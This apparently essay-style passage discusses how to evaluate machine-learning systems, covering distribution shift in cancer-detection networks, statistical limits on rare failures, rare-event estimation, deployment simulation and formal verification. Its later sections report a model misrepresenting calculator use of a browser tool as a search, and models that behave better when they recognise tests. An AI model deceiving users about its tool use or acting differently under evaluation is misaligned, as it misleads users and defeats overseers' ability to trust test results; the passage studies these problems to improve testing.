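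Coston therefore proposes an additional test of whether an algorithm predicts the intended outcome better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's race. In her admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. Failing is inconclusive, because the test is designed to make false passes unlikely and may fail some good algorithms. But if an algorithm fails for race, its developers have no evidence from this test that it predicts success and not race.

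### Slides from another hospital

Pizzochero and Ratti measured the effect of a distribution shift in medicine. They trained a small image network to recognise breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using patches of 96 by 96 pixels from microscope slides on which pathologists had marked the cancer. Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands supplied ten slides. Two were held out, and all the training patches came from the others. They trained the network five times, with different random choices each time, then tested it on the held-out slides and on 34,904 patches from another Dutch hospital, Canisius Wilhelmina, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

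They report the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen cancerous patch higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.98 ± 0.02 on the held-out slides and 0.94 ± 0.01 at the other hospital. So the network put about 2% of pairs in the wrong order on slides from the hospital it was trained on, and about 6% on slides from the other hospital.

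That is a fairly good result for a new hospital, but it has some weaknesses as evidence. Each run held out thousands of patches, but they came from only two slides. Patches from one slide share the same staining and patient, so they are far from independent, like repeated readings on a single spring. The second hospital is also only one example of a shift, and the network might make many more errors on slides from a third hospital that stains them differently.

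The AUC could also fail to reflect a problem that would matter to doctors. Suppose a darker stain raised the score of every patch by the same amount. The order of the patches, and so the AUC, would stay the same. But a doctor who used the old cut-off for calling a patch cancerous would get many more false alarms.

### Are correct answers on new slides predictions?

By the definition used for Balmer's hydrogen lines, the network's correct answers on new slides look like predictions, since nobody used those slides to build it. Pizzochero and Ratti disagree, arguing that training selects a network for the patterns in its training images, not for the individual images. A new patch from the first hospital contains the same patterns of cancer and staining as the training patches, so a correct answer on it is an accommodation, even though the network has never processed that patch.

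A patch from the second hospital shares the patterns of cancer with the training images but not the patterns of staining, so Pizzochero and Ratti count a correct answer as only partly a prediction. It would be a pure prediction only if the patch shared no patterns with those images, and the model could then be right only by luck.

They measure where an answer falls between these extremes using the network's internal representation, in which images the network treats alike are close together. Their prediction score is the average distance from a new patch to its nearest training patches, scaled to run from 0 (accommodation) to 1 (prediction). With the ten nearest patches, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. The highest score for a correct answer was 0.36.

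Pizzochero and Ratti got similar figures for ESM-2, a much larger network that fills in missing parts of proteins. They tested it on 300 proteins that a database added in 2026, about five years after the network's training data ended. The median score for correct answers was 0.17. They conclude that most correct answers from such models are closer to accommodation than to prediction.

Part of this conclusion follows from the definitions. If an answer counts as a prediction only to the extent that it doesn't depend on patterns in the training data, no reliable method of learning from data can produce many predictions. By the same reasoning, Huggins's hydrogen lines would count as accommodations, because they follow the pattern that Balmer found in Ångström's four lines.

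Pizzochero and Ratti consider a similar objection about Einstein. General relativity predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, but that prediction also depended on patterns in data Einstein already had. They reply that he chose the theory partly for principles that didn't come from the data, such as the equivalence principle, while the constraints on a network are generic. This reply works for Einstein but not for Balmer, who had no such principle, so it implies that experimental formulas in general make hardly any predictions. That seems a serious drawback, because success on data the theorist didn't use is good evidence against overfitting. The held-out slides from the first hospital provided this kind of evidence, since a network that had only memorised its training patches would probably have failed on them.

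The score is also hard to interpret. Depending on the number of neighbours, its median for correct answers ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 on held-out slides from the first hospital and from 0.10 to 0.19 at the second. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as further support for their view, but it also means that the score barely changed between hospitals while the share of wrongly ordered pairs tripled. A network can place an unusual image close to familiar ones because it does not represent whatever makes the image unusual.

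A network that had learned to recognise the first hospital's staining could do well on every slide from there, so those slides can't severely test the claim that it detects cancer, but slides with a different stain can. Pizzochero and Ratti recommend judging networks by their success under such shifts, and I think they are right, whether or not we call the successes predictions.

### Limits for "never" claims

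Suppose the company tests its model on 10,000 randomly chosen customer questions and the model never gives out an address. By the 3/n rule for runs of passed tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.0003. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.0003 would mean 300 leaked addresses a day.

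| Trials with no failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but the trials alone can't show that. Running enough trials is impractical for the most popular chatbots. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so to show that a failure happens less than once a day, OpenAI would need about 7.5 billion passing trials, or about three days of ChatGPT's messages.

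The multiplication assumes that uses are independent and that conditions stay the same. How testers choose prompts also matters. The same paper compares models using 9,000 responses each, but to only 90 prompts. If a model gave 9,000 safe responses in such a test, its failure rate on those prompts would probably be below about 0.03%. But with only 90 prompts sampled, as many as 3% of other prompts could still cause failures.

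### Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Several researchers have tried to estimate how likely rare failures are without waiting for them to happen. The probability that a response contains a failure can be measured even when it is very small. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this probability for each query in a test and look at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

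They found that for the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the probability roughly follows a power law. Suppose the failure probability is 10⁻⁸ for the riskiest of 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent shrinks in size from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. If it keeps shrinking by that factor with every tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is as follows.

| Queries | Exponent | Highest failure probability |
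|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |

Jones and colleagues tested this experimental formula by extrapolation. They used an AI model to write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the trend to the ten riskiest queries in sets of 100 to 1,000 and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by factors of thousands.

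Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average query. Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, but people trying to get round a model's safeguards change their queries when the old ones fail.

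Testers can also spend more of their effort on responses that seem to be going wrong. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model several times while it writes a batch of responses to the same prompt. At each pause they sort the unfinished responses into groups, copy those in sparsely filled groups and drop some from crowded ones. They give each response a weight and adjust it so that the copying doesn't distort the result.

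For example, suppose that 98 of 100 unfinished stories look harmless and two look ominous. Each story starts with a weight of 0.01, so the groups weigh 0.98 and 0.02. The program continues 50 copies from each group, giving each harmless copy a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 and each ominous copy 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five ominous copies and no harmless ones end up toxic, the estimated probability of a toxic story is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Badly chosen groups make the estimate noisier, but it is still correct on average.

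Liu and colleagues tried this on a small model that writes children's stories. In about a million ordinary samples from one opening, 13 stories were toxic, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The new method used only 14,336 samples per run, and ordinary sampling with that many would usually find no toxic stories. Over 40 runs, one version's estimates averaged 1.25 in 100,000.

The agreement was partly luck. Single runs typically differed from the average by more than the estimate itself, so even an average of 40 runs is uncertain by about a quarter. A rate based on 13 toxic stories is about as uncertain. By Liu and colleagues' own measure, this version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision. That saving is useful but too small to make a rate of one in a billion practical to measure. With larger models, they tested failures that ordinary sampling could also find,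 such as one that happened once in 400 responses. Each estimate also applies to a single prompt, so a company would still have to choose which prompts to test.

An estimate of zero needs particular care because the event may still be possible. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied very small models and events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs causing the event often found none and returned zero. Another method, which recombined parts of the model's internal activity, tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. But the method that overestimated could do better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as someone checking for catastrophic failures might.

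### Forecasts from real conversations

These methods still need test inputs that resemble what users will write. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took theirs from OpenAI users' recent conversations with an older ChatGPT model. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.

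For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before they looked at how often the model misbehaved in real use, although they had updated their procedure after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

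Assuming that the new model would behave like the old one worked almost as well as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, and Williams and colleagues found no support for their hypothesis that it would be more accurate overall. It was more useful for behaviours that changed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. Eleven behaviours had rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer for eight of them.

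Williams and colleagues also separated errors caused by the simulation from errors caused by differences between the old and new users' messages. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations and compared the results with its original replies. Any difference had to come from the simulation, for example from a web search that now returned different results. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. Without simulation errors, the largest remaining error, from the change in messages, would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because future conversations can't be collected in advance, but better engineering can make a simulation more realistic.

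The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so rare and serious failures still need other tests. It is also less reliable when people begin to use a model in a new way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff tried out a model designed to work on a task for a long time, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to the model while developing new tests.

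### Models that recognise tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases that matter. A spring can't detect a test, but a language model's input often contains clues that it is being tested, such as an artificial story or an obvious temptation to misbehave. If the model behaves better when it detects these clues, its test results don't apply to ordinary use.

Suppose a model would leak addresses in 1% of real conversations but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, it will pass 10,000 or 10 million of them, just as a model that never leaks would, so the tests have no severity. If it fails to recognise one test in 100, about 100 of the 10,000 tests resemble real use. If it passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate in real use is about 3%, not the 0.03% that 10,000 realistic tests would give.

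Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which sometimes mentions the possibility of a test. This may become harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests before release indicate a weakening in several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would have anyway, but testers who want to apply the results to ordinary use have to show that the suspicion made no difference.

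Testers can reduce the problem by making tests look like real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from tests, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and almost all of the examples from traditional tests. This is good evidence that the model couldn't easily tell the simulations from real use. But the simulations replay real conversations, which mostly contain ordinary requests. To find out what a model would do with a rare opportunity to cause serious harm, testers usually have to invent the situation, and invented situations are easier to recognise as tests.

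### Proofs about every input

Unlike a spring, a network is defined by its weights and the operations that combine them, which determine its output for every input. This makes it possible to prove that a small enough network never behaves in a given way.

Many networks are built from units that output a number if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, and two such units:

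h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = h₁ + h₂.

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5 when a and b are both between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many pairs of inputs, so we can't test them all. Instead, we can calculate with whole ranges. Since a − b must be between −1 and 1, h₁ must be between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y must be between 0 and 2. This proves that y never exceeds 2, but not that it never exceeds 1.5.

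The calculation gives too high an upper limit for y because it allows h₁ and h₂ both to be 1, which can't happen. To fix this, we split the inputs into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, then h₂ is zero and y equals a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, then h₁ is zero and y equals b − a, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the claim is true for every pair of inputs in the range.

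Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that splits a unit into cases only when necessary and so avoids nearly all the cases. They tried it on 45 networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 units and five inputs, which were the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Its output was one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

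One of the claims was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is almost directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching fast. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks it applied to, in about eight hours total. For a different claim, about an aircraft at a very different height, it found an input for which the network gave the wrong advice. Either result is more informative than a long run of passed tests, because the proof covers every combination of inputs in the stated range, however rare, and the counterexample shows the developers a specific error to correct.

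Scaling this up to large language models is very hard because they have billions of weights and their units interact in more complicated ways. Testing every input is also infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of some networks of the same general type as language models, but these networks were tiny and only had to pick the largest of a few numbers.

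Developers can train a network so that claims about its behaviour are easier to prove, but this usually makes it less accurate. In 2024, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues trained such networks on a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network classified about 53% of the test photographs correctly, far fewer than ordinary networks do. For about 35% of the test photographs, the researchers could prove that the network's answer was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

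The other difficulty is that a claim like "the network recognises cancer" can't be stated precisely, because nobody can define cancer in terms of pixels. If someone could, doctors could use the definition and wouldn't need the network. "The label stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 8 steps" is precise, but a proof of it doesn't cover slides from another hospital if their stain changes the colours by more than that.

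Even a precise claim can leave out what people care about. In the proof about approaching aircraft, the two speeds add up to at least 1,940 feet per second. Aircraft 1,800 feet apart would meet in less than a second, so no advice could make much difference. Passengers want to know whether the system avoids collisions, and that also depends on how the aircraft turn and how quickly pilots respond. Engineers have to measure those things.

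The company with the customers' addresses may not need a proof about its model. It can keep addresses out of the training text and write a short, ordinary program that gives the model only the records of the customer it is talking to. People can then check the program line by line to confirm that the model never receives anyone else's address. The model could still invent an address that happens to belong to someone.
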